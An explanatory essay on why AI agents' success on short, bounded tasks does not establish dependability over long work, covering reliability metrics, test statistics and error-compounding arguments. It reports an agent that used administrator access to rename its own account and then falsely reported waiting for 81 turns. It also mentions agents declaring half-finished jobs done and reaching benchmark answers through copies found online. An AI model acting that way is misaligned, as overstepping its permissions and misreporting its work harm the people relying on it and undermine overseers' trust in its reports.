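# Short-horizon and long-horizon reliability of AI systems: why success on bounded tasks does not guarantee sustained dependability

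## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI system can do well on separate tasks and still do badly over a long stretch of work. Short-horizon reliability is reliability on bounded tasks, which have a stated goal, a clear end and a result that someone can check. Long-horizon reliability is reliability in sustained operation, where records, obligations and the effects of past actions carry over from one step or task to the next. The usual scores for AI systems come from bounded tasks, so it is hard to know how far they support a decision to hand over sustained work.

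Suppose a firm uses an AI system to handle supplier invoices. An invoice arrives for £1,840 of packaging. The system reads it, finds the purchase order and the record of the goods received, checks that the three documents agree (accountants call this a three-way match), and enters the supplier, the amount and the due date in the ledger. The entry is correct, and a person can check it against the invoice in a minute.

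Now the firm leaves the same system in charge of its supplier accounts for three months, during which some 900 invoices come in. Suppliers deliver half an order, send credit notes, change their bank details and send the same invoice twice. Payments go out every week, and at the end of each month the ledger has to agree with the suppliers' own statements. In the second week, the system enters one invoice under another supplier with nearly the same name. The amount is right and the entry looks like the entries around it. The payment goes to the wrong company, and the unpaid supplier sends a reminder with a copy of the invoice. The system looks under that supplier's name, finds nothing, and treats the copy as a new invoice. The three-way match now shows the order as already billed, but the system just records the discrepancy and pays a second time, even though none of these steps was especially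 hard.

The case is invented, but the jobs in it are ordinary ones for AI systems. *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a test for enterprise finance, includes questions about three-way matches and invoices pending approval. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists finance agents for clearing open items and for resolving mismatches between goods received and invoices. According to the accounting firm GMA CPA, Penrose Labs has tested models on closing the books of a real software company, using a year of its data.

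### Agents, runs and contexts

The system in the example is an agent, which consists of a language model that acts through tools in a loop, together with its harness. A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. The harness is the surrounding software that builds the model's input, calls tools, keeps records and handles retries. When the model's output contains a request for a purchase order, the harness runs the query and puts the result into the next input. A step is one decision and action, together with the result. A run is the whole sequence of steps in one attempt, which many papers call a trajectory.

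The context is the text that the model receives at a step, including its own earlier output. The model ordinarily stores nothing between steps, so Monday's work can affect Tuesday's only through the context, notes that the harness saves, or the ledger. A wrong entry can reach Tuesday's work through any of the three.

Researchers disagree about what counts as part of an agent. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, uses the word for the model and its prompting and treats the harness as separate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes both the model and the harness. The broader definition is safer for interpreting test results because a score depends on both. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness.

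### Capability, reliability and dependability

Capability is whether a system can do a task at all, and testers usually measure it by the share of single attempts that succeed. Reliability is the chance that the system performs correctly every time over a stated amount of work, under stated conditions. R(n) is the chance that the agent handles n invoices in a row without a failure. A test on separate invoices estimates R(1). The firm wants to know R(900), which may be much lower than R(1) and cannot be higher if the test invoices resemble the firm's own.

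Even R(1) omits information about how an agent fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an average success rate cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random just as often. If the agent always fails on foreign-currency invoices, the firm can keep those away from it, but it has no such remedy when failures are random. An average also gives a formatting error the same weight as a deleted file. Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" in a wider sense that comprises consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and they regard all four as independent of raw capability.

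Dependability is the usual engineering name for the wider property. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) define it as the ability to deliver "service that can justifiably be trusted". Its attributes are reliability (continuity of correct service), availability, safety, integrity (the absence of improper alterations) and maintainability. Their working criterion is that a dependable system avoids failures too frequent or too severe to accept, so it need not be perfect. The firm may tolerate a mistyped reference number every week but not a single payment to a stranger. The attributes can also conflict, as when an agent that stops whenever a document looks odd is safer but finishes less work.

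In the same taxonomy, a failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. In the supplier accounts, the fault is the agent's choice of a supplier by name alone, the error is the invoice recorded under the wrong supplier, and the failure occurs when the money goes to that supplier. Several days pass between the wrong entry and the payment, and if a clerk corrects the entry in that time, no failure occurs. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never lead to a failure, and much of the dispute over long-horizon work is about how many do.

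What counts as correct depends on a specification, which Wang and colleagues write as S = (G, I, A, B). G is a condition on the final state, I is a set of conditions that must hold wherever they apply during the run, A is the set of actions the agent may take, and B is its budget. For one invoice, correctness depends almost entirely on G, which requires the entry to match the document. Over three months, I and A matter at least as much. For example, the agent must never pay an invoice twice (I), and it may post entries but may not alter a supplier's bank details (A). An agent can meet G while breaking I or A, and a test that inspects only the final entry will still pass it.

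### What "long horizon" can mean

People call a piece of work long for several reasons. The table applies seven of them to the invoice example, using invented but plausible figures.

| Measure | One invoice | Three months of supplier accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 12 | about 11,000 |
| Tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) | 30,000 | about 30 million |
| Clock time | 3 minutes | 3 months |
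| Human-equivalent time (what a skilled clerk would need) | 6 minutes | about 100 hours |
| Sessions (unbroken periods of activity) | 1 | about 65 |
| Outside effects | 1 ledger entry | 900 entries, the payments, letters to suppliers |
| Tasks served | 1 | 900 invoices, weekly payments, monthly reconciliations |

All seven grow together here, but in tests they often vary separately. Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, runs for more than 20 million tokens although each decision is simple, while RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, has fixed budgets of up to eight hours of clock time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes time horizons based on human-equivalent time, which measures how demanding a task is rather than how long the agent spends on it.

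Wang and colleagues describe a run that shows how badly a single count can mislead. It took place in *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), a simulated software company built to test agents. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository over the company chat, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged in to the chat as an administrator, the agent opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting. The run ended after 22 minutes and 98 actions, with nothing copied and the account still under its new name.

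That run is fairly long when measured in steps but short when measured in clock time. Only two of its actions, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent, and those two caused the damage. Resetting the agent to an earlier state would not have restored the account's old name.

Definitions in the literature differ accordingly. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions it requires. They distinguish this from long context, which is how much text a model can take in at once, and from long-term memory, which is whether information survives into later steps or sessions. Wang and colleagues instead call a task long-horizon if the result depends on what the agent carries from one interaction to the next. The agent might need to keep track of the task's current state, respect the links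 between earlier and later steps, or recover from problems. Entering 900 unrelated invoices is long-horizon by the first definition and arguably not by the second. The second definition fits the worry about sustained work better, since a mistake on one unrelated invoice doesn't affect the next.

A run can also be longer or shorter than its task requires. Repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty, and the agent's task did not require the 81 turns of waiting. An agent can also end a run too early by declaring a half-finished job done. A finding that longer runs fail more often therefore does not by itself show that length causes failure, because some of those runs are long because they were failing.

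### The argument

With these terms in place, the case against reading long-run dependability off short-task scores has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Tests sample bounded tasks.
2. Long work contains many chances to fail.
3. Errors persist and spread.
4. Many errors go unnoticed.
5. So a high score on short tasks does not license long unsupervised use.

Evidence could overturn any of the premises. Premise 1 would be false if the scores people rely on came from work as long and as connected as the work they mean to delegate. It is already false as a universal claim, because some tests use connected tasks. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) runs agents through a stream of tasks in an environment that keeps its state and changes on a schedule. It does this once with the agents' saved experience intact and once with that experience cleared between tasks. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) has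 agents develop one body of code through a series of requirements. The premise still describes common practice, in which average task success is the dominant measure, but it will become less accurate as tests like these spread.

Premise 2 would fail if extra length added no risk, so that an agent could do ten thousand operations as reliably as ten of the same kind. *Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026), which opens with the example of an agent reconciling 20,000 invoice lines, comes close to testing this. The researchers gave seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) long lists of simple operations, such as adding numbers, sorting identifiers and looking up values, and varied the length of the list separately from the difficulty of each item. As input and output together grew from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, average accuracy per item fell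 by 62.8 per cent in relative terms. The best model's accuracy per item fell from 0.909 to 0.554, and at the greatest length it got every item right in only 41 of 240 documents. The effect varied by task, and on arithmetic the same model still scored 0.961 at the greatest length. The tasks were synthetic and the models worked without step-by-step reasoning, so the figures may not carry over to an agent that can reason or use a program to do the sums.

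Premise 3 is false if an early mistake does not make later work worse. A good test is to have an agent do the same tasks both in sequence and separately, as in *SWE-Milestone*. The agent builds each new milestone on its own earlier code in the continuous setting, and starts each one from a clean reference copy in the independent setting. Equal scores would be strong evidence against the premise. *Agentic Software* (2026) reports that on a similar benchmark, EvoClaw, Deng and colleagues found that success fell from over 80 per cent on isolated tasks to at most 38 per cent in continuous work. Inherited errors probably do not explain the whole gap, since continuous work also involves a larger body of code and the accumulated effects of poor design choices.

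Premise 4 would be false if agents, harnesses or people caught most errors in time to undo them. Testing this requires successful runs as well as failed ones. Wang and colleagues examined failed runs, most of which contained evidence of the error that no agent acted on, but a sample of failures cannot show what share of all errors is caught. Whether the premise holds also depends on the setting. It may be false for a firm that checks every supplier statement weekly, but not for one that uses the same agent without that check.

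Besides the four premises, the conclusion requires that no one has a tested rule for predicting long-run performance from short-task scores. With such a rule, the firm could use the score to predict performance even if errors spread unseen. To refute the conclusion, researchers could record the short-task scores of many agents, leave the agents in service for months, and show that the scores predicted the failures closely enough to act on. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem whether any general theory can predict long-horizon reliability. The conclusion concerns what short-task success licenses the firm to expect, not whether the agent will fail. The agent might keep the supplier accounts for three months without a failure, and the firm would still have had poor grounds for expecting it to.

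Long work is still possible, because engineers can change the conditions that premises 3 and 4 describe. Fault tolerance, the branch of engineering that keeps a service correct while some of its parts fail, exists for that purpose. Based on their results, Willette and colleagues recommend giving every record a stable identifier, saving output in chunks at checkpoints, and splitting the work into small, simple units. An agent could run for a long time if it rarely errs, or if a check that uses few resources reliably catches its errors.

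Short-task scores are still useful under this argument, but they are much better at ruling agents out than at ruling them in. An agent that gets one invoice in five wrong when entering them separately will not keep the ledger accurate over 900 invoices without a great deal of checking, and the firm can learn that in an afternoon. If the agent enters 200 test invoices without a mistake, the firm has reason to run a longer trial.

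## Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The share of single attempts that succeed is usually called pass@1. Testers who run each task several times can calculate two more measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Both are averaged over all tasks. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, that task contributes 1 − (1 − p)^k to pass@k and p^k to pass^k.

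Suppose two agents each score 80 per cent on ten test invoices. The first is erratic and gets each invoice right in four out of five attempts. The second is uneven and always gets the same eight right but always fails on the other two, which are in a foreign currency.

| Measure | Erratic agent | Uneven agent |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | 99.9997% | 80% |
| pass^8 | 17% | 80% |

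Any agent that averages 80 per cent has a pass^8 somewhere between 17 and 80 per cent, and the average alone doesn't reveal where.

The right measure depends on whether someone can tell a good attempt from a bad one before it takes effect. A programmer with thorough automatic tests can let the erratic agent try eight times and keep a version that passes, so pass@8 suits her. A firm whose agent sends payments has only one attempt at each, so it cares much more about pass^k.

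Pass^k measures success over repeated attempts at one task, so it also differs from R(n), the chance of handling n invoices in a row. If the firm draws eight invoices at random from the same mix, the erratic agent and the uneven agent have the same chance of getting all eight right, 0.8^8 or 17 per cent. The uneven agent is better only once the firm knows where it fails and can keep the foreign-currency invoices away from it.

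### Repeated trials on τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k and tested customer-service agents on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent talks to a customer simulated by another language model, reads and changes records through tools, and has to follow a written policy. For example, it may process only one exchange per order, so it must collect all the items before it acts. Each task has only one correct final state of the database. A program checked that the database ended in that state and that the agent had told the customer what the task required. The customer's instructions and the starting database stayed the same from trial to trial, and only the conversation varied.

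To estimate pass^k, Yao and colleagues ran a task repeatedly and calculated the share of all possible groups of k trials in which every trial succeeded. If six of eight trials succeed, for instance, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.54.

GPT-4o, the best model tested, succeeded on about 61 per cent of single retail trials, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight trials of the same task, was below 25 per cent. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2 per cent. If it had always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the rest, its pass^8 would have been 61 per cent. Evidently, it completed some tasks nearly every time and many others only some of the time.

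The figures are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old and the test had faults. Rabanser and colleagues report that Cuadron and colleagues later found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. The drop over repeated trials persisted after GPT-4o, however, and *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) describes leading models as struggling on τ-bench as the number of trials grows. *SEATauBench* (2026), which uses corrected retail and airline tasks, divides pass^k by pass@1 to separate consistency from success. Over eight trials, that ratio would be 0.21 for the erratic agent and 1 for the uneven one.

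### Reliability measured apart from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, measured much more than repeated success. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on the 26 airline tasks that survived the audit and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They ran every task five times and used twelve metrics to measure the four parts of reliability in their wider sense:

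- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same outcome, takes similar actions and uses similar resources each time.
- Robustness is how much of its accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instruction. The researchers made a fifth of tool calls liable to faults such as timeouts.
- Predictability is whether the agent's confidence, which it states after finishing, matches its results.
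- Safety is how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm results, in the judgement of another language model.

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

For consistency of outcome, each task scores (2p − 1)^2, where p is the share of its runs that succeeded. A task with four successes in five runs scores 0.36. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, because the metric is designed to measure consistency regardless of the agent's ability. This formula corrects an error in the preprint's version, which gave zero to every task with mixed results and made the agents look less consistent than they were.

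After the correction, the main finding still held. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents became better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they did not become noticeably better at identifying which tasks they had failed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

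Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online companion, now lists accuracies from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent and reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent scores 0.85 for reliability. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. The study includes no models from after May 2026.

The reliability and accuracy ranges are not directly comparable, because an agent that fails five tasks in six still gets 0.69 for reliability, which leaves that score much less room to rise. About three quarters of the reliability gap between the top and bottom agents comes from predictability, and very little from repeatability. The top agent scores 0.83 on consistency of outcome and the bottom one 0.80, largely because an agent that nearly always fails is also consistent. An agent would score 0.83 if about a quarter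 of its tasks split four to one across five runs and the rest had the same outcome every time. The consistency score is more useful to the invoice firm than the overall score, since it means that even the top agent's result on many tasks depends on the run.

The study has other limitations. It used one harness for each benchmark and only 26 airline tasks. The researchers set the models' sampling randomness to zero wherever they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. They also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers in three ways, including through copies posted online, and closed these routes for the final version.

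An agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent, so one might object that measuring consistency separately is redundant. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent, but reply that no current agent is close to perfect on realistic tasks, so the difference between an erratic agent and an uneven one still matters. The objection becomes stronger as accuracy rises, since an agent with 99.9 per cent accuracy has very little room to be erratic. Whether 99.9 per cent is enough depends on how much work the agent does.

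### From a rate per task to a rate per month

Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the classical definition of reliability, failure-free operation over a stated period, applies to agents in general yet, because nobody has specified what counts as a failure, what demands an agent will face, or under what conditions. A firm with one ledger and familiar kinds of invoices can come closer to applying it, since it can define a failure, such as a wrong entry, and count the invoices.

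*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) gives the chance of at least one failure by time t as 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), where p is the chance of failure per input and K is the number of inputs per unit of time. For small p, this is very nearly 1 − e^(−Kpt). The table applies the formula to an agent that does 500 tasks a day.

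| Failures per task | Average time between failures | Chance of a clean day | Chance of a clean week | Chance of a clean 30-day month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5 hours | 0.7% | almost nil | almost nil |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 days | 61% | 3% | 0.00003% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 days | 95% | 70% | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 200 days | 99.5% | 97% | 86% |

An agent that succeeds on 99.9 per cent of its tasks therefore fails once every two days on average, and its chance of going a month without a failure is about one in three million. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, it would have to fail on no more than about one task in 290,000. At the original failure rate of one in 1,000, the firm with 900 invoices in three months has a 41 per cent chance of getting through the quarter without a failure.

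The formula assumes that p stays constant and that failures are independent. In practice, failures may cluster, for example when a large supplier changes the layout of its invoices and the agent misreads all of them for a week. There could then be more days without failures and a few very bad ones, even if the average number of failures stayed the same. The chance of failure may also change as work goes on, and p for a whole task already depends on how errors compound over its steps.

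### What a clean test can prove

Suppose an agent passes 300 independent test tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. In general, n tests without a failure give an upper limit of roughly 3/n. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot show that. One failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

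By the same arithmetic, if the system processes 200 test invoices without an error, its failure rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, or about 13 wrong entries among the firm's 900. The firm would need about 3,000 tests without an error to show that the rate is below one in 1,000.

The tests also have to be independent and resemble the real work. Running 60 invoices five times each produces 300 results, but the repeats add very little information about other invoices. An agent that passed all 26 audited τ-bench airline tasks would show only that its failure rate on such tasks was probably below 11 per cent, even if it repeated each task many times.

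The same problem limits METR's time horizons, which usually give the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. A METR researcher who was a main author on the original time-horizon paper explains why nobody can measure a 99 per cent horizon with the present tasks. It would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, whereas the original paper had about 170 in total. If the tasks were too alike, the sample could miss the kind of task that the model would fail in real use.

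The other obstacle is label noise, meaning tasks that are broken, unfair or wrongly marked. To measure a 99 per cent horizon, label noise has to be far below 1 per cent, which is a demanding standard. If 2 per cent of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98 per cent, and the method would put every model's 99 per cent horizon at zero. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failures by GPT-4o on the 115 retail tasks and traced four to typing errors or ambiguities in their own instructions, so at least 3 per cent of the tasks were faulty until they fixed them.

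A published 50 per cent horizon is therefore little help to a firm that needs near-certainty. The METR researcher notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 per cent or more, especially where reliability is critical and the results are hard to check.

### Testing for very high reliability

Software engineers faced a harsher version of these limits decades ago. Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control system with a permitted failure probability of 10^−9 over a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10^10 hours on average before failing, so a tester with one copy would expect to wait more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

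They also asked whether engineers could avoid the wait by extrapolating from progress in debugging. In one experiment, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend had continued, the program would have met the flight-control standard once they removed the 23rd bug, but finding that bug would have taken about 340,000 years.

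Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion and explained why progress slows. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so those left after long testing are harder to find and less worth finding. In data from a command and control system, the average time to the next failure rose about 3.7-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the system for a long time without failure. Changing an agent's model or prompt raises the same difficulty, because the tests that the old version passed are weaker evidence about the new one.

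Office work rarely needs a failure rate anywhere near as low as 10^−9, and agents can be tested faster than flight-control systems. Butler and Finelli's calculations show that testing takes much less time when a system receives few inputs and testers can run them faster than they arrive. The agent that needs a failure rate of one in 290,000 to probably get through a month without failing would have to pass about 876,000 tests in a row to demonstrate that rate at 95 per cent confidence. That is nearly five years of its ordinary work, but at three minutes a task, 1,000 copies could finish the tests in two days.

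The harder part would be checking the results. At a minute per result, a person would need about 14,600 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work. An automatic checker would be faster, but it would have to be wrong far less often than the agent. The firm would also need 876,000 realistic invoices that differ in the ways that matter. For agents, then, the supply of good tests and trustworthy checking probably limits testing more than machine time does.

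Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recognise the same shift. They write that cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the marking had become more important. They also reject the common reading of their earlier paper as setting a fixed numerical limit. In their view, how much anyone can claim depends on the system, the evidence available about it, and what engineers know about systems of that type. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all such cases.

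Operating experience is one way to add evidence. If the firm's agent enters 30,000 invoices without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate falls to about one in 10,000, and the evidence comes from real invoices rather than a tester's guess at them. The calculation holds only if the firm would have noticed a failure and if the agent and the work stayed much the same throughout. Operating experience also cannot justify the first month of use, because there is none yet. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some systems could start out under less stringent requirements, provided that people openly treat this as a decision about acceptable risk.

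Littlewood and Strigini argue that evidence about design, such as good engineering practice and formal proof, mainly supports the claim that a system has no faults of a certain kind, rather than that it fails at a particular low rate. In 1993 they found that combining such evidence with tests allowed stronger claims, but that these were often still several orders of magnitude weaker than critical systems required. Strigini (2025) adds in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses in support of very low accident probabilities are often wrong.

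Little about a language model can be proved in this way, but more may be provable about the harness around it. Rabanser and colleagues list as an open question whether small components that engineers can verify, such as programs that check an agent's output, could give meaningful guarantees about a larger agent. The National Research Council argued in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) that a claim of dependability must state explicitly what it covers. In the supplier accounts example, a rule in the payment software could block any second payment against an order that is already fully billed. The rule might take only a few lines of code, and an engineer could check it far more thoroughly than anyone can test the agent. It would have stopped the duplicate payment, but not the first payment to the company with the similar name.

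## How small error rates multiply over many steps

In the simplest model of a multi-step task, an agent gets each step right with the same probability p, the steps are independent, and any error makes the whole task fail. The agent then gets the first two steps right with probability p × p, and all t steps with probability p^t.

The formula also gives the number of steps, H, that the agent can complete at a chosen success rate s. Setting p^t equal to s and taking logarithms gives t × ln(p) = ln(s), so H = ln(s)/ln(p). With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, H is about 69 steps.

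| Chance that a step is right | One invoice (12 steps) | A 200-step task | Three months of supplier accounts (11,000 steps) | 50% length | 99% length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89% | 13% | almost nil | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 98.8% | 82% | 0.002% | 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 98% | 33% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

An agent that gets 99% of steps right therefore fails most 200-step tasks. One that gets 99.9% right completes most of them, but it would get through the three months of supplier accounts without an error only about once in 60,000 attempts. To have an even chance of doing so, it could average no more than one error in about 15,900 steps.

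### LeCun's argument against language models

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this reasoning to criticize language models, which are autoregressive: they write one token at a time and take their own earlier tokens as input. If each token has a probability e of leaving the set of continuations that could still lead to a correct answer, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun accepted that training can make e smaller, but he held that only a non-autoregressive model could remove the problem entirely. *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces his posts with notes in Japanese.

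Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the half-life, or 50 per cent length, is about 70 tokens if e is 1 per cent and about 700 tokens, roughly a page of text, if e is 0.1 per cent.

LeCun himself acknowledged a weakness in the argument in 2024, when he called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Fridman asked whether the truth in the training data might correct a model's errors. LeCun thought not. He said fine-tuning might cover 80 per cent of the questions people ask, but there are vastly more possible prompts than any training can cover.

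In the replies to *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter observed that a model reasoning in writing can state a wrong answer and then revise it. The chance of error then falls as the text gets longer, which the formula rules out. Another commenter replied that there was still a second worry. A model learns mostly from text that people wrote, so it has few examples of how to continue after its own mistakes, and it may drift further from the statistics of human text the longer it writes. Others answered that this drift matters only if the result stops making sense, and that long documents tend to be modular, so each part depends less on what came before.

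Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, state the conditions formally by assuming that only one answer is right and that each token is wrong with probability e if every token before it is right. In their view, compounding under these conditions shows only that a model can fail to carry out a plan. The model may still have learned to choose each next token almost perfectly, and a program that checks for errors and backtracks could then get the right answer out of it. They are more worried about training, because on some tasks that require looking ahead, a model never learns to choose the next token accurately, and no such program can make up for that. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) also treats a fundamental limit as speculation that needs investigating.

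The success rates of working agents limit how large e can be. If an agent completes a 30,000-token task nine times in ten, it can make a fatal error in no more than about one token in 285,000 on average. It may well write wrong tokens far more often than that, but nearly all of them must be harmless or get corrected. LeCun's formula can still hold for such an agent, with a half-life of nearly 200,000 tokens instead of 70.

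Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, try to explain this by replacing the single error rate with two. Most of the risk of error comes from a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, and the rest follow almost automatically from the text around them. If k of the n tokens are key tokens with error rate a, and the others have error rate b, the chance of a correct answer is about (1 − a)^k × (1 − b)^(n − k). If a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens with a 1 per cent error rate, and the other tokens have no errors, that chance is about 40 per cent. With a 1 per cent error rate on every token, it would be about 0.004 per cent.

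Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9 per cent of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If that share stays fixed as texts get longer, success still decays exponentially, but about eleven times more slowly. Their stronger claim, that success may level off, holds only if the number of these key tokens stops growing. They offer this as a hypothesis and have not fitted it to data.

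LeCun was still using the formula in September 2025, when his slides included it with the words "assuming independence of errors" (PPC Land, *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*). He now relies mainly on other arguments. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build world models, which predict the consequences of actions, at his startup AMI. According to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he said at a talk in Paris in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. The article attributes this to their lack of understanding of the physical world.

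Errors can compound over any long chain of predictions, including those made by world models rather than language models. TuttoTech's *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) describes H-JEPA, a world model that LeCun and four colleagues presented in October 2026. According to 凤凰网's *反对Agent，反对RSI，杨立昆新模型反对当下一切AI叙事* (2026), their paper notes that single-level world models accumulate prediction errors on long tasks because they must take many small steps. H-JEPA stacks several levels, and the higher ones look further ahead and set subgoals for the lower ones.

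### Small gains in accuracy, large gains in length

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) adopt much the same assumptions as LeCun, for illustration, and reach the encouraging conclusion that small gains in per-step accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. If per-step accuracy rises from 80 to 90 per cent, the number of steps a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing without error rises from about 3 to about 7. If accuracy rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent, that number rises from about 69 to about 693. On a test of single steps, the first improvement would appear as ten percentage points and the second as less than one.

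Sinha and colleagues also ask how accurate each step must be to keep doubling the 50 per cent length, the number of steps a model can complete half the time. After d doublings from a single step, the required accuracy is 2^(−1/2^d). Doubling the length from 64 steps to 128 requires per-step accuracy to rise from 98.92 to 99.46 per cent, and the next doubling requires only another 0.27 points. Scores on short tasks could therefore look almost flat while the length of task a model can complete grows exponentially. The researchers suggest that this could explain why gains on short tests have slowed while METR's time horizons have grown exponentially. METR measures length in human working time, not steps, so the comparison is only suggestive.

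LeCun and Sinha agree about the algebra. Halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate. That length is still limited for any error rate above zero, but each further reduction in the error rate extends it. Which of these matters more depends on how far and how fast the error rate falls, and the formula doesn't predict that.

A flat score can also hide a lack of progress. If an agent completes 300 test steps without an error, its per-step success rate p is probably at least about 99 per cent, but the number of steps it can complete without error half the time could be 69 or 10,000. Faulty test items add to the uncertainty. Short tests are therefore least informative about long tasks when accuracy is high, which is also when small differences in accuracy matter most.

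### Testing the four assumptions

The formula assumes that p is constant, that steps are independent, that nothing corrects an error, and that every step is necessary.

A constant p is a fair assumption when the agent repeats the same kind of work under the same conditions, for example if the harness gives it one invoice at a time and clears the context in between. The steps within each invoice can differ in difficulty. Suppose eleven of the twelve steps each succeed 99.99 per cent of the time, but choosing the supplier succeeds only 90 per cent. The agent gets about 90 per cent of invoices right, as it would if every step succeeded 99.1 per cent of the time, and the formula works for any number of such invoices.

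The assumption that each step carries the same risk of error fails if accuracy changes during a run. Sinha and colleagues found lower accuracy at the hundredth turn than at the first, even when every earlier answer in the context was correct. Risk can also be concentrated at the start. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a puzzle in which the model gets a list of links between points, forming several paths out from a central point, and has to write out the path that reaches a given goal. Choosing the first point on the path requires looking ahead, but the model can find each later point by looking up the previous one in the list. Nearly all the risk is therefore in the first choice, and a longer path should add very little. Toby Ord's half-life model assumes a constant risk per unit of human working time instead of per step, so it could fail for the same reason.

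Independence is a reasonable assumption for errors with unrelated causes, such as tool calls that time out at random, but people can easily misjudge which errors violate it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes how a model that has written one wrong token then builds on corrupted text. This can make a bad run much worse, but it does not change p^t, the probability of a run with no errors, because the run had already failed at the first wrong token.

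Shared causes of error change the result. Suppose that half of an agent's 200-step tasks are easy and it makes no errors on them, while on the other half it gets 98 per cent of steps right. Its average accuracy per step is 99 per cent, so the formula predicts that it will complete 13 per cent of tasks. It actually completes 51 per cent, because all the errors occur in the hard tasks. Using an average p can therefore make some long tasks look less feasible than they are.

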